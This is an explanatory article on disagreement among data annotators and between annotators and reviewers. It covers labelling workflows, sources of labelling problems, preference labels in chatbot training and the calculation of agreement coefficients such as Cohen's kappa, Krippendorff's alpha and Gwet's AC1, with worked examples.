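# Disagreement among data annotators and between annotators and their supervisors: measurement, causes and effects on trained models

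## How data are labelled and checked, and what counts as disagreement

Data annotation, or labelling, means attaching judgements to raw data so that the data can be used to train or test a machine learning model. An annotator may mark which photographs contain a bicycle, which comments are abusive, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Most annotators are people, though language models now do some of the work. A supervisor is anyone with authority over an annotator's labels: a reviewer who checks individual labels and can change or reject them, a quality manager, the client who pays for the data, or the researcher who commissioned it.

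Annotators often give the same item different labels, and supervisors often disagree with annotators. A model learns from the labels a project keeps, so how the project settles these disagreements affects what the model learns. The main case today is chatbots, whose developers collect preference labels (records of which of two responses an annotator judged better) and use them to train the model to give responses people favour.

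### From a concept to a final label

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer health questions more helpfully. A user who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot produces two replies. Reply A is cautious and says little more than to ask a pharmacist first. Reply B is more detailed. It gives the usual dose, explains that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, and adds that taking it for a day or two is unlikely to hurt a healthy adult.

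Someone has to turn the company's concept, "helpful", into a task for annotators. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) distinguishes the annotation scheme, which lists the labels an annotator may give, from the guidelines, which are the written instructions for when to give each label. It recommends testing both in a small pilot, then labelling in batches and checking each one, so that annotators can be retrained or the guidelines rewritten before the next. Companies that buy preference labels work to a tighter schedule. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the buyer and the vendor agree on instructions after signing a contract, and the labels then arrive weekly, typically for about six weeks. The first weeks are mostly spent on calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the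 early batches than of the late ones.

Suppose the guidelines for the medication item read "choose the reply that is more helpful to the user", and the scheme allows A, B or "neither is acceptable". The first annotator picks the cautious reply and the second picks the detailed one. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, compare labelling to answering a survey question, which takes four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming an answer from it, and fitting that answer to the options on the screen. Disagreement can arise at any step. Here it arises at the first, because one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "keeps the user out of trouble" and the other takes it to mean "answers what the user asked". It could also arise at the second step, if only one of them knew about the interaction between the drugs, or at the fourth, if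 the screen offered only A and B to an annotator who thought both replies were poor.

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) had 14 annotators label the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising. To qualify, they had to score at least 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. During the work, 2% of the items were checks with a known answer, and the project paused and retrained anyone who fell below the required level. Two annotators labelled each comment independently, and their label stood if they agreed. A senior validator reviewed the disagreements, and a small panel handled the hard cases. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems that involve several images, added a check that did not depend on a dispute. Each week, senior reviewers re-examined a random 5% of the examples without knowing who had labelled them.

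The medication item has two conflicting labels, so it goes to adjudication, which produces a final label or set of labels. Adjudicators differ in how much freedom they have. In *ReportLogic* (2026), which had three annotators compare pairs of research reports, an expert chose the verdict that the written criteria supported best, or worked through the disputed criteria until the label fitted the guidelines. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a test of AI on blood-cancer patients' records, the adjudicator could adopt either annotator's answer or give an independent one. Neither reply in the medication item warns that taking ibuprofen with lisinopril can harm the kidneys, so the reviewer overrules both annotators and enters an independent label, "neither is acceptable".

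It is hard to know how many projects take this much care, because some may do the work without reporting it. Among publications on text datasets with manual annotation, Klie and colleagues found that 22% mentioned a pilot study, 41% a validation step and 9% control questions. Where adjudication applied, 34% used a majority vote, 14% had someone decide by hand, and 46% did not make the method clear.

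### Equal standing and unequal standing

The medication item now contains two different disagreements. The two annotators have equal standing, so the project needs an outside rule, such as a third vote or an adjudicator, to choose between their labels. A disagreement between an annotator and the reviewer needs no such rule, because the reviewer's role gives their label priority.

Disagreement between annotators appears in the record as low agreement, which a manager may blame on the people, the guidelines or the item, whereas disagreement with a reviewer tends to appear as an annotator's mistake. Both annotators of the medication item would be marked wrong, although the guidelines had no rule that a missing kidney warning disqualifies a reply.

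Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, argue that faults in the design of a task systematically look like faults in the annotators, because annotators do the visible work. They imagine a research group whose only instruction is to supply "a good output from a chatbot". Even the best annotator would have to guess which chatbot to use and what "good" means. They also describe the opposite case, in which annotators use ChatGPT after the researchers have clearly told them not to, and the researchers can do little about it. In both cases, the researchers see the result as "bad data".

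### Why the supervisor's label is not automatically the truth

A gold label is one that a project treats as correct, usually because an expert set it or because several people agreed on it. Some authors call the second kind a silver label. Projects need gold labels to score annotators, but Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that a gold label only stands in for the true value, which may be unknown or contested.

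Supervisors often know more than annotators. The reviewer may be a pharmacist, or may have attended the meeting where the client explained what the chatbot is for. Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the client's purpose can lead to different labels. The reviewer's verdict on the medication item is correct as pharmacology, but it is the wrong label if the company wanted the better of two imperfect replies.

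Experts also disagree with each other. In *Quality aspects of annotated data*, Beck (2023) describes a study of occupation coding, the sorting of job descriptions into categories, in which experts agreed with each other about as often as laypeople did, or as the two groups did with one another. A common recommendation in that field is still to use two coders and then an expert adjudicator. Beck warns that projects that assume expert labels are correct can miss the experts' biases. Errors in finished datasets support this to some extent. Klie and colleagues cite estimates of wrong labels that range from 5.8% in ImageNet, a standard image collection, to as much as 30% in GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion.

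A more modest use of adjudication is to find out why labels differ. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which studied factual errors in models' medical answers, used it to learn whether an annotator had missed something, mislabelled it or really disagreed. This requires keeping the original labels. The Bangladesh project kept both first labels, the annotators' confidence scores and the validator's decision alongside the final label, so anyone can check whether the validator disagreed with both annotators.

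### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. For labels, this means either that different annotators agree (inter-annotator agreement) or that one annotator gives the same label again later (intra-annotator agreement). Validity is whether the labels capture what they are meant to capture. Klie and colleagues note that nobody can observe validity directly, so projects measure reliability and hope that reliable labels are also valid.

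High agreement among annotators does not guarantee that their labels are correct. Suppose there are 100 medication questions, each with two replies, and the more informative reply always leaves out a serious danger. The client takes "helpful" to mean "leaves the user safer", but the guidelines use only the word "helpful", and three annotators all read it as "more informative". They choose the more informative reply every time, so every label is wrong by the client's meaning. Yet any two of the annotators agree perfectly, and each will also match their own earlier labels if they repeat the task a month later.

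Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, have a model of labelling that makes it clear why extra annotators don't help here. They write the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error that comes from the item itself, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's own stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the noise of the moment, such as tiredness. (For the medication item, think of $Y$ as a score that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better".) One of their illustrations is the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. An annotator with medical knowledge marks it true on both occasions and another marks it false on both, which is a difference in $\rho$. If the tendencies and the noise are zero on average, then averaging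 over many annotators makes them fade, and what remains is $\mu_j + \beta_j$. A misreading that all annotators share behaves like $\beta$. It pushes everyone the same way and survives any number of votes.

A shared misreading would also get past much of the checking described above. The Bangladesh project accepted a label whenever two annotators agreed, so a misreading they shared would enter the dataset unless the 2% of items used as checks exposed it. A random review like OMIBench's is more likely to catch the error, provided the reviewers don't share the misreading.

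Low agreement doesn't always mean that the labels are inaccurate. The equation assumes one true label per item, but Chew and colleagues also give a version in which each annotator has their own true answer, which suits questions of taste or value. Two people can disagree on such questions and both answer accurately. Klie and colleagues call reliability necessary for validity, which holds best where there is one right answer.

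### Five sources of labelling problems

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers, and sorted labelling problems by where they come from. This table gives their definitions and remedies, with variations on the medication item as examples.

| Source | Definition | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | The guidelines say to check every dose, and a tired annotator misses that reply B gives ten times the usual one | Retrain the annotator, give feedback, or remove the annotator |
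| Ambiguity | The instructions do not contain enough information to settle the label | "More helpful" leaves open whether caution or detail counts for more | Improve the instructions or refine the scheme |
| Impossibility | The data do not contain enough information to settle the label | A processing fault cut reply B off halfway | Process the data again or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Both annotators know the risks but differ on how much risk an adult should be free to take | Improve the instructions or refine the scheme |
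| Annotator identity | The annotator does not belong to the group whose labels the project wants | The client wants patients' preferences, and an annotator has a chatbot choose | Filter the annotators |

Under this scheme, the original disagreement over the two replies is mostly ambiguity. Retraining either annotator would do little, but a sentence about safety warnings in the guidelines might have settled it.

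The table gives better instructions as the remedy for both ambiguity and subjectivity, but for subjectivity this seems only a partial remedy. Instructions can tell annotators whose values to apply, but they don't make the annotators' own values agree, and they would hide those values from a client who wanted to know them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a sharper distinction. If annotators differ in their values, it may be right to build models that adapt to different people, but if they differ in how they read a word like "helpful" (as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, for example), the question should be fixed.

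Telling the two apart is difficult. Harvey and colleagues suggest giving annotators the same items again, to separate ambiguity from subjectivity, and adding a "cannot be labelled" option, to separate ambiguity from impossibility. Ghafouri and colleagues identify a problem with the first test: someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be just as consistent as someone with a firm opinion. Repeating items can reveal carelessness and passing moods, but finding a stable misreading requires asking annotators what they took the word to mean, or comparing how different groups use it.

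Annotator identity is the newest of the five categories and the easiest to confuse with error. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a report that Google told contractors rating its Gemini model to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. A contractor with no medical training could follow every instruction on the medication item and still not be qualified to rate it.

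### What a preference label does in training

A preference dataset stores, for each prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. This format cannot record a reviewer's judgement that neither is acceptable, so the project must drop the item or choose a preferred response anyway. Lambert stresses that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Degrees of preference can also be lost. Some early projects had annotators use an eight-point scale and then reduced the answers to a two-way choice for training.

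From these pairs developers train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r$, and then they train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B is

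$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the cautious reply, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85. If they split 50 to 50, the gap is zero, and it is zero whether all 100 were indifferent or two camps of 50 were each certain. Many developers take a majority vote first, according to Halpern and colleagues, in which case the 70–30 split enters training as though it were unanimous.

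Giving each response a single score produces one ranking for everybody. The method therefore treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways this assumption can fail. People's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Annotators can also want different things. In that case, according to a result the paper cites, comparisons between two responses alone cannot recover the mix of preferences among the annotators, and a developer would need them to rank three or more responses at a time.

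## How agreement is calculated, and what the numbers hide

The project on Bangladesh's July Uprising admitted only annotators who scored at least 0.65 on Cohen's kappa. How demanding that standard is depends on how many labels there are, how common each one is, and how much agreement the formula attributes to chance. Statisticians have proposed several formulas, which can give very different figures for the same labels.

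### Raw agreement and luck

Suppose two annotators, Priya and Tom, each label the same 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe.

| Table A | Tom: unsafe | Tom: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya: unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Priya: safe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Percent agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Here it is 80 out of 100, so $p_o = 0.80$. Some of those matches would occur even if neither annotator had read the replies. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time with two equally likely labels and a third of the time with three, so raw agreement tends to be higher when there are fewer labels. It also rises when one label is very common. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests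 for information. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

Chance-corrected measures share one formula:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if annotators chose labels without regard to the items. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level expected by chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

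The measures differ in how they estimate $p_e$. The oldest, known as S, assumes that all $q$ labels are equally likely, so $p_e = 1/q$. A project can therefore raise its S by adding labels that nobody uses. Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the two annotators' labels and takes the overall share $\bar{p}_k$ of each label $k$. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, keeps each annotator's own shares, $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$:

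$$p_e^{\pi} = \sum_k \bar{p}_k^{\,2} \qquad\qquad p_e^{\kappa} = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

In Table A, everyone uses each label half the time, so both formulas give $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and both coefficients equal $(0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.60$.

Pi and kappa differ only when one annotator uses a label more often than the other. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi, or the related alpha below, for judging a labelling procedure, because kappa leaves out some of the difference between a strict and a lenient annotator. In many projects only one annotator labels each item, so that difference makes the dataset less repeatable. Artstein and Poesio also see a use for kappa's approach, since a recommendation to buy a share is more persuasive when it comes from an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst than from two optimists. The gap between the coefficients is usually small, and it shrinks as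 the number of annotators grows.

### Several annotators, missing labels and near misses

Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators by counting pairs. If $m$ annotators label item $i$ and $n_{ik}$ of them choose label $k$, the agreement on that item is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik} - 1)$$

Fleiss' kappa scores each item by $P_i$, the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. When three annotators split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so $P_i = 1/3$, even though a majority vote would settle the label. The observed agreement $p_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items, and the chance agreement $p_e$ is calculated from each label's share of all annotators' labels combined. Because it pools the labels this way, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name. Every item must have the same number of labels, but different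 people may supply them.

Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement and also allows for degrees of disagreement. It compares observed disagreement $D_o$ with expected disagreement $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j} d(v_{ui}, v_{uj}) \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} d(v_a, v_b)$$

Here $m_u$ is the number of labels that item $u$ received, $v_{ui}$ is one of those labels, and $n$ is the total number of labels on items that have at least two. $D_o$ compares labels within each item, and $D_e$ compares every label in the dataset with every other. Items with a single label are excluded because they have no pairs to compare. The factor $1/(m_u - 1)$ weights each remaining item in proportion to its number of labels. Without it, an item with many labels would dominate because it has far more pairs.

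The distance function $d$ sets how serious each disagreement is. For unordered labels, it is 0 for a match and 1 for anything else. For numerical ratings, it is usually the squared difference. In Table A, $D_o$ is 0.20 and $D_e$ is 0.5025, so alpha is 0.602, almost the same as pi. The derivation in Artstein and Poesio shows that two-annotator alpha approaches Scott's pi when the labels are unordered and none are missing. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa under those conditions.

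Weighted kappa brings degrees of disagreement to Cohen's measure:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\,p_{kl}}{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\,p_{1k}\,p_{2l}}$$

where $p_{kl}$ is the share of items that one annotator labels $k$ and the other labels $l$, and the weight $w_{kl}$ is 0 for a match and larger for worse mismatches. Artstein and Poesio work through 100 utterances that two annotators sorted into statements, requests for information and "checks", a category that lies between the two. The annotators matched on 88. Ordinary kappa is 0.801, and it rises to 0.816 if a disagreement that involves a check counts as half a disagreement.

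The right weights depend on how the labels will be used. Suppose a preference scale has the options "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" and "B much better". If the weights grow by one per step, a disagreement between the two "A" answers counts as much as one between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better". But if the developer reduces the scale to a choice between A and B before training, only the second disagreement affects which reply is preferred. In that case, a distance of 0 between answers on the same side and 1 between answers on opposite sides would work better.

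### Which measure suits which task

This table follows the way James sorts the measures by type of data, and adds warnings from Klie and colleagues.

| Task | Suitable measures | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| One unordered label, two annotators | Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, alpha | A rare label can pull all three down |
| One unordered label, several annotators | Fleiss' kappa, alpha | Only alpha allows missing labels |
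| Ordered categories | Weighted kappa, alpha with an ordinal distance | The result depends on the weights |
| Numerical ratings | Intraclass correlation, alpha with squared distance | Some versions ignore a constant gap between annotators |
| Rankings | Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho | They compare order only |
| Marked spans of text | F1, unitised alpha, gamma | F1 has no correction for chance |
| Boundaries between segments | WindowDiff, boundary edit distance | The result depends on the tolerance for near misses |

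A preference between two replies is an unordered label with two values. If the project shuffles which reply appears as A, the two labels come up about equally often, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is close to 0.5 and kappa is roughly $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. Observed agreement of 75% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.50. A third option such as "neither is acceptable" changes $p_e$, so kappas from projects that offered different options are hard to compare.

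Kendall's tau measures agreement between two annotators who rank the same replies. It is the number of pairs of replies they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two annotators rank four replies and differ only on which of the worst two comes last, they agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

Correlation can overstate agreement on ratings, because it measures whether scores move together, not whether they match. In an example from Klie and colleagues, one judge rates four items 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 3, 4, 5 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 0.94, although the judges never give the same item the same score. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the items, has several versions. A version that ignores a constant gap between the judges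 gives 0.90, and one that counts the gap as disagreement gives 0.42. Alpha with squared distance gives 0.18. A strict reviewer who always scores two points below the annotators could therefore appear to agree with them almost perfectly on a measure that ignores constant gaps.

For marked spans, such as the dangerous sentences in a medical answer, the usual measure is F1. If one annotator marks 8 spans, another marks 10 and 6 match exactly, then F1 is $2 \times 6/(8 + 10) = 0.67$. If one annotator's span is a word longer than the other's, it counts as a complete miss. Computing kappa word by word avoids that problem but creates another, because most words are unmarked and the annotators agree on nearly all of them. Unitised alpha and gamma account for partial overlap and correct for chance. They are harder to compute, which may be why Klie and colleagues found only one dataset paper that used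 unitised alpha.

### When one label is rare

Now suppose that Priya and Tom label another 100 replies, few of which are unsafe.

| Table B | Tom: unsafe | Tom: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya: unsafe | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Priya: safe | 10 | 78 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They again agree on 80 replies, but two people who each marked a random 12% of replies unsafe would be expected to agree on $0.12^2 + 0.88^2 = 0.789$ of them. Kappa is therefore $(0.80 - 0.789)/(1 - 0.789)$, or about 0.05.

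Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards results like this as a fault in kappa and pi, and proposes a coefficient called AC1. His starting point is that annotators guess on only some items, so $p_e$ should cover only those. For two labels, an annotator who guesses will match the other about half the time. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the labels. If $p$ is the overall share of "unsafe" labels, his estimate is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even split and near 0 when one label dominates. This gives

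$$p_e^{AC1} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4p(1-p) = 2p(1-p)$$

For $q$ labels the general form is $\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \bar{p}_k(1-\bar{p}_k)$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa.

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected agreement under kappa | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Expected agreement under AC1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

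Gwet's main argument is that kappa depends on how common a label is, even when the annotators' skill stays the same. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of safe replies and 95% of unsafe ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of replies regardless of how many are unsafe. If half the replies are unsafe, kappa is 0.81, but if only 5% are unsafe, it falls to 0.45. Xie (2013) also presents Gwet's AC1 as a better alternative to kappa for unordered labels.

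Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure. They take reliability to be the ability to tell categories apart, and when nearly every item belongs to one category, annotators can show that ability only on the rare one. They show that kappa for a rare label is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. In Table B, Tom marked as unsafe only 2 of the 12 replies that Priya did. The same reasoning applies to the annotators who are 95% accurate. When 5% of replies are unsafe, half of the replies that each of them marks as unsafe are safe, so the lower kappa reflects a real weakness in those labels.

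AC1 also treats a lopsided set of labels as evidence that the annotators were not guessing, which is doubtful. Two people who each marked a random 12% of replies unsafe, without reading any, would on average agree on 79% of them, which gives an AC1 of 0.73. Table B's AC1 is only slightly higher, at 0.75. Gwet's own example has a similar weakness. Two raters classified 125 people as having a trait or not, and agreed on 94.4% of them. Pi is slightly negative, which Gwet presents as a paradox, and AC1 is 0.94. But the raters gave only seven "no" labels in total, and they never both gave one to the same person.

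Users of a safety dataset want to catch unsafe replies, so the low kappa in Table B is the more useful warning for them. AC1 or raw agreement is better for someone who only cares how often a typical label would be repeated. Either way, the project should publish the four counts so that readers can calculate every coefficient. It can also collect more evidence about the rare label. Artstein and Poesio repeat Krippendorff's advice that the sample should contain each label often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. For a label that annotators use 12% of the time, the sample needs $5/0.12^2$, or about 350 items.

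### Annotator against reviewer

All the chance-corrected measures used so far for safe and unsafe labels give the same value if the two people swap places. That suits two annotators of equal standing. But when one is a reviewer whose label replaces the other's, it matters who chose which label, and these measures don't show that.

Suppose Tom is now reviewing Priya's work. They still disagree on 20 of the replies in Table A, but in every case Priya chose "safe" and Tom changed it to "unsafe".

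| Table A, one-sided | Reviewer: unsafe | Reviewer: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: unsafe | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Annotator: safe | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Raw agreement is still 0.80. Because the two people now use the labels at different rates, expected agreement under kappa drops to $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, and kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.62. Pi and AC1 stay at 0.60. A manager could not tell from any of these figures that the reviewer is applying a stricter standard.

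McNemar's test does detect it. The test looks only at the disagreements, and asks whether they run one way more often than chance would allow. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers in each direction, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

In the original Table A, $b$ and $c$ are both 10 and the statistic is 0. In the one-sided version it is $20^2/20 = 20$. If each disagreement were equally likely to go in either direction, all 20 would go in the same direction about twice in a million trials. Stuart's test extends this comparison to three or more labels. Artstein and Poesio mention a proposal to discard data that fail it, but when the disagreement is with a reviewer, it is better to find out whether the guidelines ever included the stricter standard.

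A balanced result doesn't rule out systematic disagreement. Priya might be too lenient on ten medical replies and too strict on ten jokes, and the two would cancel out. Repeating the comparison for each topic or rule helps. With thousands of items, though, the test will pick up differences too small to matter, so the project team also needs to know their size.

The overturn rate, which is the share of an annotator's labels that the reviewer changes, measures the size of the disagreement. It is 20% in both versions of Table A, but calculating it separately for each label shows how they differ. In the original table, the reviewer would overturn 20% of "safe" labels and 20% of "unsafe" ones. In the one-sided table, the reviewer overturns a third of the "safe" labels and none of the "unsafe" ones. If Table B described an annotator and a reviewer, the reviewer would overturn 10 of 12 "unsafe"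 labels (83%) but only 10 of 88 "safe" ones (11%). The rate also depends on which items are reviewed. A reviewer who handles only disputed items will overturn a far larger share of labels than one who checks a random sample, and only the random sample can be used to estimate the rate for the whole dataset.

With more than two labels, a confusion matrix (a table that counts every combination of the two annotators' labels) shows which categories they disagree on. In the example of 100 utterances, agreement was 88% and kappa was 0.80, a level that many researchers would accept without looking further. But in all 12 disagreements, one annotator had labelled the utterance a request for information, while the other had labelled six of them statements and six checks. A clearer definition of a request for information might remove most of the disagreement.

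All of this assumes that the reviewer judges each item independently, as the chance-corrected formulas require. In many workflows, the reviewer sees the annotator's label first and then accepts or changes it. Suppose that a reviewer working alone would disagree on 20 replies in Table A, ten in each direction, but accepts half of those labels because they look plausible. Agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.90, kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and the overturn rate halves, although neither the annotator nor the guidelines have improved. Hiding the annotator's name, as *OMIBench* did, cannot prevent this if the label is visible. To measure the effect, a project can have the reviewer label a random sample without seeing the annotator's labels and compare the results with those of ordinary review.

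Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's conditions for a fair test of agreement: annotators must work separately, they must follow written instructions fixed in advance, and other researchers must be able to recruit similar people. Annotators who discuss hard cases before labelling them break the first condition. Long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research rather than because they followed the instructions. If a client's staff agree with each other but the hired annotators do not, the guidelines may omit something the staff already know.

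### Agreement with oneself

Intra-annotator agreement uses the same formulas to compare the labels one person gave the same items on two occasions. Without it, researchers cannot tell how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from people who would also contradict themselves.

Few projects check whether annotators give the same item the same label twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported this intra-annotator agreement. Many of the other papers involved no labelling, but 56 is still very low. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen did not give enough information to tell how long annotators had waited before labelling items again, and most of the rest repeated items within a single session, when annotators may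 remember their answers. Two earlier studies varied the interval, and both found that annotators were less consistent when it was longer.

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment in two rounds, two weeks apart. From each of four datasets they chose 50 items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and 16 crowdworkers completed both rounds.

| Task | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with oneself |
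|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Annotators changed about a quarter of their own labels. The items were chosen for their difficulty, so this is not an estimate for ordinary data, and the figures are raw percentages, uncorrected for chance. The inconsistency was widespread rather than limited to a few careless people: every annotator's self-agreement fell between 67.5% and 81.5%. It was also no worse for offensive language than for the supposedly objective question of whether one sentence follows from another.

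They propose combining the two kinds of agreement in a reliability–stability matrix, where stability means agreement with oneself.

| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement with oneself** | Subjective: people hold different but steady views | Straightforward item and good labelling |
| **Low agreement with oneself** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labelling | Systematic errors, or values that changed between rounds |

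The bottom-right cell should be nearly empty, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose one annotator gives label $k$ to an item with probability $p_k$ and another does so with probability $r_k$, and that these probabilities stay the same on each occasion. Then

$$\sum_k p_k r_k \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k r_k^2\Big)$$

In the long run, the rate at which two annotators agree with each other cannot exceed the average of the rates at which each agrees with themselves, unless something changes for everyone between the rounds, such as a revision of the guidelines.

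The other cells are harder to interpret. Abercrombie and colleagues had two researchers mark items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, to test whether the matrix would predict their judgements. The two kinds of agreement had no significant relation to those judgements. Agreement between the researchers was also low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. With so few items and annotators, the experiment might have missed a modest relation, but for now the matrix is an unconfirmed idea about causes. The stable misreadings that Ghafouri and colleagues warn about would also fall in the "subjective" cell.

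Repeat labelling is just as useful for checking reviewers, although project teams tend to think of it as a check on annotators. If Tom relabelled the replies two weeks later and changed 15 of his own labels, it would be wrong to count all 20 of his corrections to Priya's work as her mistakes.

### Thresholds and margins of error

The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff's standards for alpha are stricter. He regarded 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions, and later described even 0.8 as a low standard. The Bangladesh project's minimum of 0.65 would count as substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, but is just below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

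Klie and colleagues call these boundaries arbitrary and note that they have no theoretical foundation. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for the boundaries they proposed. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art", though in their experience data with values below 0.8 are often unreliable.

A fixed threshold also means different things for different tasks. If two annotators each label 85% of items correctly, spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong labels, and see every label equally often, their kappa is 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. The same accuracy therefore counts as moderate agreement with two labels and substantial agreement with five. A threshold also doesn't show whether data are good enough for training. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement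 coefficients were poor predictors of how well a model would learn, because noisy labels did less harm when the disagreements had no pattern for the model to learn. A consistent difference between a reviewer and an annotator is therefore worse for training than their kappa suggests.

Small samples add uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that are compatible with the sample. For Table A, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of

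$$\frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}} = \frac{1}{0.5}\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{100}} = 0.08$$

so the interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, which covers both "moderate" and "substantial". For Table B, where a fuller version of the formula is necessary, it runs from about −0.17 to 0.27. Another method, bootstrapping, draws items from the sample at random with replacement, recalculates the coefficient each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. It works for alpha, which has no simple formula. Klie and colleagues suggest at least 500 items as a rule of thumb, enough to measure a value of 0.8 to within about 0.05.

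These intervals cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items but not from the choice of annotators, which can matter more when a project has only two or three annotators. Artstein and Poesio advise using more than two because a larger group is less likely to share the same odd reading of the guidelines.

Testing whether agreement is significantly better than chance is much less useful. Cohen himself considered this trivial to know, since people normally expect far more agreement than that from a measurement.

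### How dataset papers use agreement

Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labelling or checking. About half of the papers with human annotators gave at least one measure of agreement. The most common measures were Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, alpha and percent agreement. About 11% of the papers that measured agreement used only percent agreement.

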